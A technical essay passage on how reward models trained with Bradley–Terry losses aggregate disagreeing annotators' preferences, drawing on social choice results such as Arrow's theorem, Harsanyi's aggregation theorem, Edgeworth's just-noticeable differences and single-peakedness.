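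The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model, Mistral-7B, on the real judgements. On new examples, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 per cent of the time with the amounts and 51.1 per cent without. When they gave more weight to examples where annotators had stated larger amounts, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. On differences of style, the method without the amounts did better, at 66.7 per cent against 55.6. One would expect this pattern if the amounts directed training towards the improvements that mattered more. A separate test with simulated preferences showed a much larger advantage, but that test used exact utility differences with no human error.

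Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the stated amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This evidence is weak, since the model's logistic curve describes the random error in judging one pair of responses, not how the true differences vary from pair to pair. Their better evidence is that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone.

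None of these experiments tests whether stated amounts are a fair way to settle disagreements. Only one annotator judged each training example, and on a small set that several people judged, agreement was about 67 per cent. To put the annotators on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's answers. They justify this by proving that multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant does not change which model that person prefers. But this rescaling can change the overall result when people disagree. Suppose that, in the 70–30 example, the larger group typically states amounts of about 1 and the smaller group about 5. After the division, everyone's preference has a strength of about 1, the average moves from −0.8 to 0.4, and $y$ wins again.

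## Comparing one person's gain with another's

Dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation already compares people, because it treats a typical preference of Kim's as being as strong as a typical preference of Lee's, however strongly each of them feels. Sen's theorem shows why a rule that adds utilities needs some such comparison. Different kinds of comparison allow different rules.

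### Levels, units and both

"Kim is better off with A than Lee is with B" compares *levels* of welfare, while "Kim gains more from getting A instead of B than Lee loses" compares a gain with a loss, which economists call a comparison of *units*. A person can be able to make one kind of comparison but not the other. For example, a doctor may see that one patient is sicker than another without knowing which would benefit more from the only free bed. Under *full comparability*, both kinds of statement make sense.

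The following table gives the information-invariance condition for each kind of comparison.

| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the group ranking | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | $U_i \to \varphi(U_i)$, with the same increasing function $\varphi$ for everyone | Maximin |
| Units | $U_i \to a\,U_i + b_i$, with the same $a > 0$ for everyone | The utilitarian sum |
| Both | $U_i \to a\,U_i + b$, with the same $a > 0$ and $b$ for everyone | Maximin and the sum |

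Maximin ranks each option by the utility of whoever is worst off under it, and the utilitarian sum adds everyone's utilities. The next table shows why each rule needs a different kind of comparison. Each cell under A and B gives Kim's utility, then Lee's.

| | A | B | Sum favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 9, 2 | 5, 4 | A, by 11 to 9 | B, by 4 to 2 |
| Kim's 9 lowered to 5.5 | 5.5, 2 | 5, 4 | B, by 9 to 7.5 | B, by 4 to 2 |
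| 10 added to Lee's utilities | 9, 12 | 5, 14 | A, by 21 to 19 | A, by 9 to 5 |

If we can compare only utility levels, lowering Kim's 9 to 5.5 changes nothing, because all four numbers stay in the same order. The ranking by sum still reverses, so it uses information we don't have. Adding 10 to Lee's utilities leaves every gain and loss unchanged, but the maximin ranking reverses.

Few rules are possible when only levels of utility can be compared. Blackorby and Bossert report that a continuous rule that treats people alike and respects unanimity must rank options by the utility of whoever occupies one fixed position, such as the worst off, the best off or the person in the middle. Median grading uses the middle position. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, gives up continuity. When the worst-off people under two options are equally well off, it compares the next worst off, and so on.

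The corresponding result for units comes from d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Suppose there are finitely many people and at least three options, and a rule returns a complete and transitive ranking for every profile of bounded utility functions. The rule ranks options by

$$\sum_i U_i$$

if and only if it satisfies four conditions:

- IIA, in the form that Sen gave it for utilities.
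- Strong Pareto. If everyone is at least as well off with A as with B, then A is at least as good. If someone is also strictly better off, A is strictly better.
- Anonymity. Exchanging people's utility functions does not change the ranking.
- Invariance when everyone's utilities change by the same multiplier and each person's by a separate constant, as in the "Units" row above.

A two-person example shows how these conditions produce a sum. IIA and strong Pareto together imply that the ranking of options depends only on the utilities they give people. Suppose A gives Kim 10 and Lee 0, while B gives Kim 4 and Lee 6. By anonymity, (10, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 10), so we can compare (0, 10) with (4, 6) instead. Subtracting 6 from Lee's utility in both leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. A and B therefore tie, and each has a total of 10. If A had given Kim 11 instead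 of 10, strong Pareto would have ranked it above B.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that if we replace anonymity with the requirement that nobody is a dictator, the rule must rank options by a weighted sum of utilities whenever their weighted totals differ. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, as long as at least two are positive. Anonymity makes the weights equal, but only for utilities that somebody has already expressed in a common unit.

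Establishing that unit takes more than knowing whose gain is larger. Suppose Kim gains if A is chosen over B, Lee and Max both lose, and Kim's gain is larger than either loss. We still don't know whether Kim's gain exceeds the two losses combined. Roberts shows how a third option, C, can make that comparison possible. If Lee prefers C to B by exactly as much as Max prefers B to A, then the gap between C and A for Lee equals the two losses added together, and we can compare that gap with Kim's gain. But this makes the choice between A and B depend on C, which was supposed to be irrelevant to it. Roberts proves that if a rule without a dictator may use only the order of gains and losses between A and B, it must give equal weight to two people and ignore everyone else.

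Blackorby and Bossert report that under full comparability, with three or more people, a few further conditions leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum except perhaps when totals tie. One of these conditions is that people who are equally well off under both options should not affect the choice between them. Maskin's 1978 paper *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* derives the utilitarian sum from full comparability, but it requires continuity, which rules out leximin. Maskin considered it "somewhat arbitrary" to assume, as d'Aspremont and Gevers had, that we can compare gains but not levels.

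### Harsanyi's theorem and its free weights

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at a weighted sum in 1955 by considering choices under risk. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, restates his theorem for an AI that combines people's preferences. Suppose that each person, and the AI, chooses between gambles by maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. Suppose also that the AI prefers one gamble to another whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of gambles on which everyone agrees. Then the AI must maximise the expected value of

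$$W = \sum_i c_i\,U_i$$

for some fixed numbers $c_i$.

To see why other formulas fail, suppose the AI's utility equals that of the worse-off person. One outcome gives Kim 10 and Lee 0, another gives Kim 0 and Lee 10, and a third gives both of them 4. A coin toss between the first two gives each person an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it to the third. But the AI values either result of the toss at 0 and the third outcome at 4, so it chooses the third against both people's preferences. The post uses similar reasoning to argue against adding a separate term for equality to an AI's goals.

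People who dislike the conclusion can still reject a premise, as a commenter on the post pointed out. One such premise is that the AI maximises expected utility. Another comment described two agents, one that only wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that only wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of success. A fair coin toss gives each a 50 per cent chance, which is better for both than fighting. Choosing either outcome for certain leaves one of them with nothing. An AI that refuses to make either agent worse off than fighting would must therefore prefer the toss to both certain outcomes, which an expected utility maximiser cannot do. A weighted sum would give the whole universe to the agent with the larger $c_i$, however small the difference.

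The weights therefore matter a great deal, but Harsanyi's theorem does not determine them. They have no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities, because doubling Kim's utilities and halving her weight leaves $W$ unchanged. When a commenter raised the problem of utility monsters, the post's author replied that the AI could multiply a monster's utility function by a small coefficient. The theorem allows this, but it also allows a small coefficient for anyone else.

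Another post, *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, notes that the original theorem allowed some people's votes to count more than others' and that equal weights require an added assumption. Mongin (1994) lists two other arguments Harsanyi made for utilitarianism. One is a version of the "veil of ignorance", in which an observer chooses for society without knowing which member they will be. The other is a direct argument that comparisons between people have a factual basis. Behind the veil, an equal chance of being anyone gives everyone the same weight, but the observer must still compare being Kim with being Lee. That comparison has to come from the second argument or from somewhere else.

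### Where training sets the weights

A reward model fitted to many people's choices has to weigh those people somehow. Part of the weighting comes from how the Bradley–Terry formula treats mistakes. Suppose that person $i$ chooses response $y$ over $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{U_i(y)-U_i(y')}{s_i}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is that person's noise scale. A large $s_i$ means that the person often chooses the response they like less. The standard model has no $s_i$. It gives everyone the same noise scale, so it treats two people who choose equally consistently as having equally strong preferences.

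Suppose we know Kim's and Lee's utilities on a common scale. Kim gains 1 from $y$ and has a noise scale of 0.25. Lee loses 1.5 and has a noise scale of 1.5, perhaps because Lee is tired or reading in a second language.

| | Gain from $y$ | Noise scale | Gain divided by noise scale | Probability of choosing $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Lee | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.269 |
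| Together | −0.5 | | 3 | 0.625 |

If both people make the same large number of comparisons, $y$ wins 62.5 per cent of the time and its fitted reward is about 0.51 points higher, even though $y$ leaves the two worse off by 0.5 in total. $y$ wins because Kim, who prefers it, answers more consistently. If both had a noise scale of 1, $y$ would win only 46 per cent of comparisons and have the lower fitted reward.

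More data about each person can reduce the error in the earlier 70–30 example, where everyone had the same noise scale, but it can't reduce this one. Suppose the developer records who gave each label and fits a separate reward for each person. The fitted gaps are 4 for Kim and −1 for Lee, which add up to 3, so $y$ now wins by more. But each person's choices depend only on the ratio of gain to noise scale. Kim would make exactly the same choices if she gained 4 with a noise scale of 1, and so would Lee with a loss of 1 and a noise scale of 1. In that case $y$ really would be better for the two of them overall.

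To separate the effect of noise from the effect of stakes, the developer would need a question on which Kim and Lee have equally much at stake. The developer could then attribute any difference in their consistency to noise. But choosing such a question already requires comparing how much each of them has at stake.

The number of labels each person supplies also affects the weighting. The Bradley–Terry loss has one term per label, so someone who labels three times as many comparisons has three times the influence. If Lee labels three times as many comparisons of $y$ and $y'$ as Kim, $y$ wins only 45 per cent of their combined comparisons and scores lower than $y'$. The result reverses once Lee supplies slightly more than twice as many labels as Kim, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

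The loss therefore satisfies d'Aspremont and Gevers's anonymity condition only if everyone labels the same comparisons equally often. A developer can restore equal influence by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels supplied by the person who gave it. But Kim's consistency would still count as strength of preference.

A developer who fits a separate reward for each person or group must put those rewards on a common scale before adding them. Rescaling everyone to the range from 0 to 1, as in the earlier example with Kim and Lee, makes everyone's best outcome equally good and everyone's worst outcome equally bad by definition. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) illustrates a possible consequence with five children in a kindergarten and two options, x and y. Four of the children prefer x, which lets each choose from 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth has a fatal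 illness, and dies under x but receives treatment under y.

With only two options, rescaling gives each of the four children a gain of 1 from x and the fifth child a gain of 1 from y, so the rescaled sum is just a majority vote, which x wins by four to one. Suppose we add an option z, in which the fifth child gets treatment and the others have no toys, and the four children's utilities rise in proportion to the number of toys. After rescaling, they value y at about 0.999 and x at 1, while the fifth child still values y at 1 and x at 0. The total is now 4.996 for y and 4 for x. Adding z saves the fifth child's life even though z comes last, because the other four children's loss of one toy is now small compared with having no toys at all.

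The same thing can happen with responses to a prompt. If every response in the pool is harmless, an annotator's mild dislike of one phrase may cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Adding a dangerous response shrinks the rescaled dislike to almost nothing. So if developers rescale this way, their choice of which responses to sample affects how much each person's preferences count.

### Just-noticeable differences as a unit of welfare

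The idea of measuring welfare in units of noise is much older than reward models. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote, "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." A *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change a person detects with a fixed probability, usually 75 per cent. Psychologists have studied these thresholds since the nineteenth century, for example by asking people which of two objects is heavier. Edgeworth proposed that one just-noticeable improvement for Kim should count as much as one for Lee.

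With the logistic formula, a person chooses the better response 75 per cent of the time when it is better by $s_i \ln 3$, or about 1.1 times their noise scale. This just-noticeable difference is about 0.27 for Kim and 1.65 for Lee. Kim gains about 3.6 just-noticeable differences from $y$ and Lee loses about 0.9, so Edgeworth would choose $y$ too. A Bradley–Terry fit uses the same unit as Edgeworth, but it averages the probabilities of people's choices instead of adding up their gains. In the 70–30 example, Edgeworth's sum favours $y'$, while the fitted reward favours $y$.

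*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) defends Edgeworth against the objection that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. It argues that standard consumer theory is wrong to assume that indifference is transitive. Most people can't tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from one with a single grain, or one grain from two, and so on, but they can tell a sweet cup from an unsweetened one. Counting the noticeable steps between two options gives a common measure of how strongly different people prefer one to the other. The published version, *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019), claims that data on consumers' choices are enough to make the comparison.

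They also argue that the unit fits common moral judgements. Suppose Jim uses a wheelchair, Bob doesn't, and their workplace has one parking space next to the building. Most people would give it to Jim because getting around is harder for him. In Edgeworth's terms, having to climb two steps makes no noticeable difference to Bob but a large one to Jim.

Their formal argument is a theorem about a society that has its own threshold for noticing differences. It relies on a condition called Consistency. If a change affects only Kim, society strictly prefers the change exactly when Kim does. Society must therefore ignore changes too small for Kim to notice. It follows that an improvement of one just-noticeable difference for Kim raises society's utility by exactly one of society's own thresholds, and so does an improvement of the same kind for Lee. When people's utilities differ only by whole numbers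 of these steps, society's utility is a constant plus

$$\sum_i \frac{U_i}{\delta_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is person $i$'s just-noticeable difference.

Argenziano and Gilboa call Consistency relatively innocuous, but it assumes most of what they set out to show. If society has a single threshold and must notice exactly what each person notices, everyone's threshold has to count equally. Someone who thinks that Kim's smallest noticeable pleasure matters less than Lee's smallest noticeable pain would therefore reject Consistency.

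They raise their own objection with an example in which two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many steps in quality between the bottles and a novice notices few, so Edgeworth's rule gives the connoisseur the better one. That seems unfair if the connoisseur learned to tell wines apart because of better luck in life. Annotators differ in the same way. A professional editor may notice a dozen differences between two paragraphs that seem interchangeable to most readers, so a rule that counts noticeable differences would give the editor more say over how a model writes for everyone.

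Labelling data also make it harder to treat noise as a measure of welfare. In the coffee example, people choose inconsistently because they can't taste the difference. But people can usually see how two written responses differ, and can choose consistently between them while hardly caring. An annotator who always picks the response with British spelling will seem to have an overwhelming preference, while one who agonises over two answers about euthanasia and picks differently on different days will seem nearly indifferent.

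This also weakens a practical argument for the unit. Argenziano and Gilboa say misreporting is difficult because people who pretend to be less sensitive lose weight, and nobody can pretend to detect differences they can't perceive. But an annotator who can see which response is which can gain weight by always picking the one they favour. Consistent choices are good evidence of strong preferences only if people's mistakes come from failing to perceive how much better one option is for them.

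### Whether comparisons have a factual basis

Lionel Robbins said in the 1930s that comparisons of welfare between people were meaningless, and Roberts writes that Robbins's view still influences welfare economics. Pearce describes a similar attitude in Arrow and in Paul Samuelson, who held that an assumption is meaningless if it places no restriction on empirical data. If they are right, we might learn something about annotators from the noise scale, but nothing about whose gain is larger.

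Critics of this position appeal to cases where almost nobody hesitates to compare people's gains and losses. Roberts quotes Sen's remark that we have "no great difficulty" in accepting that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Similarly, in his kindergarten example, Pearce reverses his judgement when he learns what is at stake for the fifth child, although every child's ranking stays the same. He calls this a change in his guess about what each option would be like for the children. Such guesses can be better or worse informed, so they can apparently be right or wrong.

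These cases are persuasive because the differences are so large. They show that some comparisons are reasonable, but they don't show exactly how to weigh Kim's preference about the tone of an email against Lee's. A reward model needs such a weighting for every disagreement in its data.

Researchers also disagree about whether a group needs such comparisons. Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable principles require them. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, says that most social choice theorists now reject this claim, because a rule can avoid dictatorship by giving up IIA instead, as the Borda count does. Baccelli accepts this narrow point but argues that giving up IIA amounts to allowing comparisons between people that IIA had excluded. D'Aspremont (2008), in *Interpersonal utility comparisons (new developments)*, likewise notes that scoring methods have become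 a way to introduce such comparisons.

Roberts shows how this works for the Borda count. Someone who wants to maximise total utility but knows only people's rankings has to guess the utility gaps between options. With no other information, the expected gap between neighbouring options is the same everywhere, so counting one point per step is a sensible guess. But this treats one step in Kim's ranking as worth the same as one step in Lee's. A Bradley–Terry fit with free scores ranks responses in Borda order, so it also treats different annotators' steps as equal, even when annotators never make mistakes and all label the same pairs.

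Even if facts did establish full comparability, some questions about fairness would remain unanswerable. Roberts considers a rule that ranks utilities of 10 for each of two people as exactly as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Full comparability leaves the zero point and the size of the unit arbitrary, so the ranking must stay the same after any common rescaling. Halving the distances from 10 turns (8, 14) into (9, 12), and doubling them turns it into (6, 18). The rule must therefore rank both as equal to (10, 10). It cannot allow a little inequality and penalize inequality more heavily as it grows. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a society in which everyone is destitute from one in which everyone is rich. Roberts says that a rule sensitive to these differences would need an independent standard, such as a fixed level of welfare that counts as adequate.

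Reward models provide even less information for comparing people. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so a separate reward for each group would still have an arbitrary zero. A developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group could not identify it from the choices alone, and would have to decide which reward levels count as equally bad for different groups.

Sen suggested a more cautious approach, which Roberts calls partial comparability. We specify a range of plausible exchange rates instead of one, and rank two options only when every rate in the range gives the same answer. In the example with Kim and Lee, the separately fitted gaps were 4 and −1, so $y$ is better overall if Lee's noise scale is less than four times Kim's. A developer who is confident that the ratio is at most three can choose $y$. If the ratio could be as high as six, its true value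 in the example, the developer must leave the two responses unranked. A reward model cannot leave them unranked, because it gives every response a number.

Weights can exist without anyone choosing them. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a competitive market's allocation of goods maximises a weighted sum of utilities, and that under certain assumptions each person's weight is proportional to their wealth. They call this "one dollar one vote". The weights depend on what people owned at the start. Pooled training gives each label one vote, and in effect treats people whose labels are more consistent as caring more.

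Training therefore still requires comparing Kim's gain with Lee's, and the data determine only part of that comparison. With enough labels, we can measure how consistently each of them chooses. The assumption that equal consistency means equal welfare is built into the loss, and no number of comparisons between responses can test it. A trained reward model does have the common scale that Yudkowsky's question took for granted, but the developer stipulates it, usually by leaving the noise parameter and the label weights at their defaults.

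## One dataset and a limited representation as restrictions on preferences

A rule could settle disagreements without comparing Kim's gain with Lee's if the profiles that cause trouble never arose. Majority voting uses only rankings, and it works well whenever the majorities are consistent with one another. Arrow ruled out this defence by requiring an answer for every possible profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required this because he imagined choosing a rule before finding out what people prefer. He accepted that we sometimes know something about their preferences in advance. For example, if people care only about what they themselves consume, a rule doesn't need to handle anyone who wants less.

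Such a restriction helps only if it excludes the right profiles. Suppose Kim, Lee and Max divide six slices of pie, and each wants as many as possible. Division A gives them three, two and one slices, B gives them one, three and two, and C gives them two, one and three. Lee and Max prefer B to A, Kim and Max prefer C to B, and Kim and Lee prefer A to C, so the majorities form a cycle even though everyone is predictably selfish. Le Breton and Weymark survey the many attempts to replace unrestricted domain with economic assumptions like this one in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) say in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* that Arrow's theorem carries over to such settings.

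### Preferences along a line

The best-known restriction that does help is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Given an arrangement of the options along a line, a person's ranking is *single-peaked* if, of any two options on the same side of their favourite, they prefer the one nearer to it. A profile is single-peaked if the same arrangement makes everybody's ranking single-peaked, although people may have different favourites.

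Suppose three responses to a prompt differ only in length. Kim ranks them short, medium, long; Lee ranks them medium, short, long; and Max ranks them long, medium, short. Medium beats short with the votes of Lee and Max, and both medium and short beat long with the votes of Kim and Lee. The majority ranking is medium, short, long, with no cycle.

This works for any odd number of people with single-peaked rankings. If we line people up by their favourite among any three options, the middle person's favourite beats any option to its right, because the middle person and everyone further left prefer it. It beats any option to its left for the same reason. So one of the three options always beats the other two, which is impossible in a cycle. Condorcet's rankings are not single-peaked in any arrangement, because each option is last in one of them, and a single-peaked ranking of three options never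 puts the middle one last.

On single-peaked profiles, majority voting with an odd number of people meets all of Arrow's other conditions, but the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not, because it still ranks responses by Borda count. In the next example, five people rank short (S), medium (M) and long (L) responses, and the last three columns give the Borda totals.

| | Three people | Two people | S | M | L |
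|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | S, M, L | M, S, L | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Second profile | S, M, L | M, L, S | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Every ranking is single-peaked along the same line, and nobody changes their mind about S and M, but M still overtakes S, which violates IIA. To benefit from single-peaked preferences, a developer therefore has to choose a rule suited to such preferences. One such rule is the fit to majority labels, which reproduces the majority ranking whenever that ranking is consistent.

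The developer would also need evidence that preferences over responses have this form. For each prompt, one arrangement of the responses would have to suit every annotator. That is believable when responses differ only in length, or only in bluntness. It is much less believable when they differ in two ways at once, as in this example, where we score each response for detail and caution and give each person an ideal combination:

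| | Detail | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 4 | 0 |
| Response C | 2 | 3 |
| Kim's ideal | 1 | 0 |
| Lee's ideal | 4 | 1 |
| Max's ideal | 1 | 2 |

Suppose each person prefers whichever response is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. Kim's ideal is 1 unit from A, 3 from B and about 3.2 from C, so Kim ranks them A, B, C. Lee ranks them B, C, A, and Max ranks them C, A, B. These three are Condorcet's rankings. If the responses differed only in detail, or only in caution, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked. The cycle appears because the responses differ in both. A developer could collect comparisons between responses that differ in only one respect, but the reward model would still have to score responses that differ in many.

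### A single profile

Another defence is that training uses one dataset, whereas IIA compares the results of two profiles. Economists made the same objection soon after Arrow published his theorem. Ian Little wrote in 1952 that if tastes changed, there would be "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason why the new order should resemble the old one. Paul Samuelson argued in 1967 that welfare economics needs a ranking for only one profile, whichever it is. He and Abram Bergson had proposed their own social welfare function, which ranks states of society in line with some ethical view and respects unanimous preferences.

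In reply, several economists proved versions of Arrow's theorem that use only one profile. Parks (1976) published one in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published another the same year. Robert Pollak gave a clearer version in 1979. Fishburn's (1987) survey of impossibility results has a chapter on these theorems.

IIA restricts nothing when there is only one profile, so these theorems replace it with two other conditions. *Neutrality* requires that if everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, and everyone who prefers B to A also prefers D to C, then the group ranks A against B as it ranks C against D. *Diversity* requires the one profile to contain enough different patterns of disagreement. In Pollak's version, for every way the people could rank three imaginary options, there must be three real options that they rank that way.

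In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) give a short proof for two people. Suppose Kim ranks A, B, C and Lee ranks C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, so the group does too. They disagree about A and C. If the group sides with Kim, by neutrality it must side with her on every pair they disagree about, which makes her a dictator. If it sides with Lee, Lee is a dictator. If it ties A and C, transitivity puts C above B, because A is above B. The group then sides with Lee on B and C, so by neutrality it must also side with Lee on A and C, which contradicts the tie. The proof doesn't change anyone's ranking.

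With more people, neutrality has to become slightly stronger. If the group prefers A to B, it must also prefer C to D whenever C has at least the same supporters against D and no additional opponents. It follows that if some people get their way on one pair when everyone else disagrees, they get their way on every pair on which they all agree. Call such people *decisive*. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. Now take the smallest decisive set and suppose it has at least two members. Feldman and Serrano assume that some three options then divide people as follows:

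| Some members of the set | The other members | Everyone outside the set |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Everyone in the decisive set prefers A to B, so the group does too. If the group prefers A to C, the people in the left-hand column have prevailed against everyone else, so they are decisive by themselves. Otherwise the group ranks C at least as high as A, and therefore above B, so the people in the middle column have prevailed against everyone else and are decisive. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the smallest one. The smallest decisive set therefore contains only one person, a dictator.

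How much a single dataset protects against this depends on its diversity. In an example from Feldman and Serrano, three people rank four options, from best to worst, as abcd, cabd and acdb. Majority voting gives the consistent ranking acbd, which differs from each person's own ranking. If the third person swaps a and b, making their ranking bcda, majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

A defender can question Parks's original diversity condition because it needs at least $3^n$ options for $n$ people, or about 3.5 billion for twenty annotators. But the weaker condition in the proof above needs far fewer, and Condorcet's three options are enough for three people. Whether a real dataset contains the disagreements this weaker condition requires is an empirical question.

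One can also accept the dictator. In a single profile, a dictator is anyone whose strict preferences the group ranking always matches. Lee was a dictator when the group voted on response length, because the majority ranking happened to match Lee's. The economist Aanund Hylland thought this was not necessarily wrong, since one person may "be on the winning side on all issues". However, Pollak's diversity condition guarantees that the dictator disagrees with everyone else on some pair of alternatives, and the dictator wins there too.

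Samuelson rejected the neutrality condition. He imagined two people who each want as many as possible of 100 chocolates. Many observers would take one chocolate from a person who has all 100 and give it to the second person. By neutrality, the group must then side with the second person in every dispute between divisions, so the best division gives that person all 100. Feldman and Serrano reply that the observer could have called the divisions before and after this transfer equally good, and then neutrality would make all the divisions tie. They add that majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any procedure that only counts who prefers which option in each pair.

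One dataset is enough to show that a Bradley–Terry fit violates neutrality. In the earlier example with three colours, two people rank R, G, B and three rank B, R, G. The same two people prefer R to B and G to B, and the other three disagree both times. Yet the fit puts R above B and B above G, so the two people get their way on the first pair but not the second. A defender can justify this by saying that R is more widely acceptable than G, but that differs from Samuelson's reason, which was that the group should consider how many chocolates each person has. The fit puts R above B because of how people compare R and B with G, which IIA forbids.

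In practice, rejecting neutrality also means rejecting IIA. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that the standard proof of Arrow's theorem first derives a form of neutrality from his other conditions. They call the dispute over one profile or many a "red herring". Samuelson wanted a social welfare function for any society, whatever its members preferred, so he needed an answer for every profile, but he rejected any requirement connecting those answers.

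Having only one dataset does not restrict the domain of a reward model's training procedure, because the training code accepts any set of labels. A developer who appeals to the single dataset is only declining to promise that different datasets would produce consistent results.

Such a guarantee is useful even if training happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on errors in the input. If annotators mislabel some comparisons involving B, a developer would want to know whether A and C could change places. Developers also retrain, fitting new reward models to new comparisons as their language models change. The annotators and responses usually change too, so two successive datasets rarely provide an exact test of IIA. But if the same annotators relabel the same responses and change their minds only about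 B, a new ranking of A and C would need an explanation, and the developer could no longer reply that there was only one dataset.

### Responses that the model cannot tell apart

A reward model can also hide a disagreement if it doesn't represent what people disagree about. It usually converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, called an *embedding* or representation, and computes the score from those numbers alone. If two responses have the same embedding, they get the same score, however strongly people prefer one of them.

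Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what this does to aggregation. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of comparisons that one response wins against another across all annotators. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every such share and does not have to give responses scores. A reward model's *excess loss* is the amount by which its own loss exceeds $\mathcal{L}^*$. Finally, let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all the pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from the pair in question. Then

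$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The embedding loss measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost measures how badly the scores fit the win rates that remain visible. The split is exact because $\tilde p_\phi$ and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ are constant across pairs with the same embeddings, and $\bar p$ averages to $\tilde p_\phi$ over those pairs, so nothing is left over.

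Their example is Condorcet's cycle again, with win rates of two thirds, but each response now has two yes-or-no features. The first response, (1, 0), beats the second, (0, 1), which beats the third, (1, 1), which beats the first. A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it must predict an even split between them, although the first actually wins one third of the time. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three, but no set of scores fits the win rates, because the score differences around the cycle always add up to zero and the win rates require a total of $3\log 2$, or about 2.08.

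If all three responses are equally likely and the developer draws the two in each pair independently, the best scores give these losses:

| What the model sees | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

With one feature, the win rates that remain visible are all exactly one half, so the cycle is hidden. But the model fits people's choices no better than before, because in both cases it gives all three responses the same score.

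To describe richer embeddings in general, Dong and colleagues consider a series of them in which each new dimension $d$ adds detail and removes none. They prove that, for rewards whose predicted win rates stay within certain limits,

$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* \;\ge\; 2e_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_\delta^2\,\bar P_d^{\,\delta}.$$

Here $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. The quantity $\bar P_d^{\,\delta}$ is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a visible cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least $\delta$, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided majority. The constant $\ell_\delta$ is the score difference that gives a win rate of $\tfrac12+\delta$. In the three-response example with both features, the bound is about 0.012 when $\delta$ is one sixth, which is well below the actual excess loss.

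As the embedding gains detail, $e_d$ cannot rise. The probability of a visible cycle tends to increase, because the model can distinguish responses whose differences it previously averaged away. Dong and colleagues prove only that a lower bound on this probability never falls as dimensions are added, so the probability itself might fall at some steps. A similar bound holds for direct preference optimisation.

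They tested this on synthetic data and three collections of human preferences. In the synthetic data, several types of annotator had utilities made up of a consistent ranking, a component that produced cycles when the types were pooled, and random noise. Each item had a binary code, and the model received only its first $d$ digits. The human data were joke ratings from Jester, rankings of sushi types, and judgements of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. A pretrained text encoder turned each joke, sushi type or response into an embedding, and the model gave one score to each group of items it could not tell apart.

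In all four cases, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The results were similar for reward models and direct preference optimisation, and Jester and Sushi showed the same pattern with a second encoder. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which Dong and colleagues take as evidence that the richest representation may not be the best.

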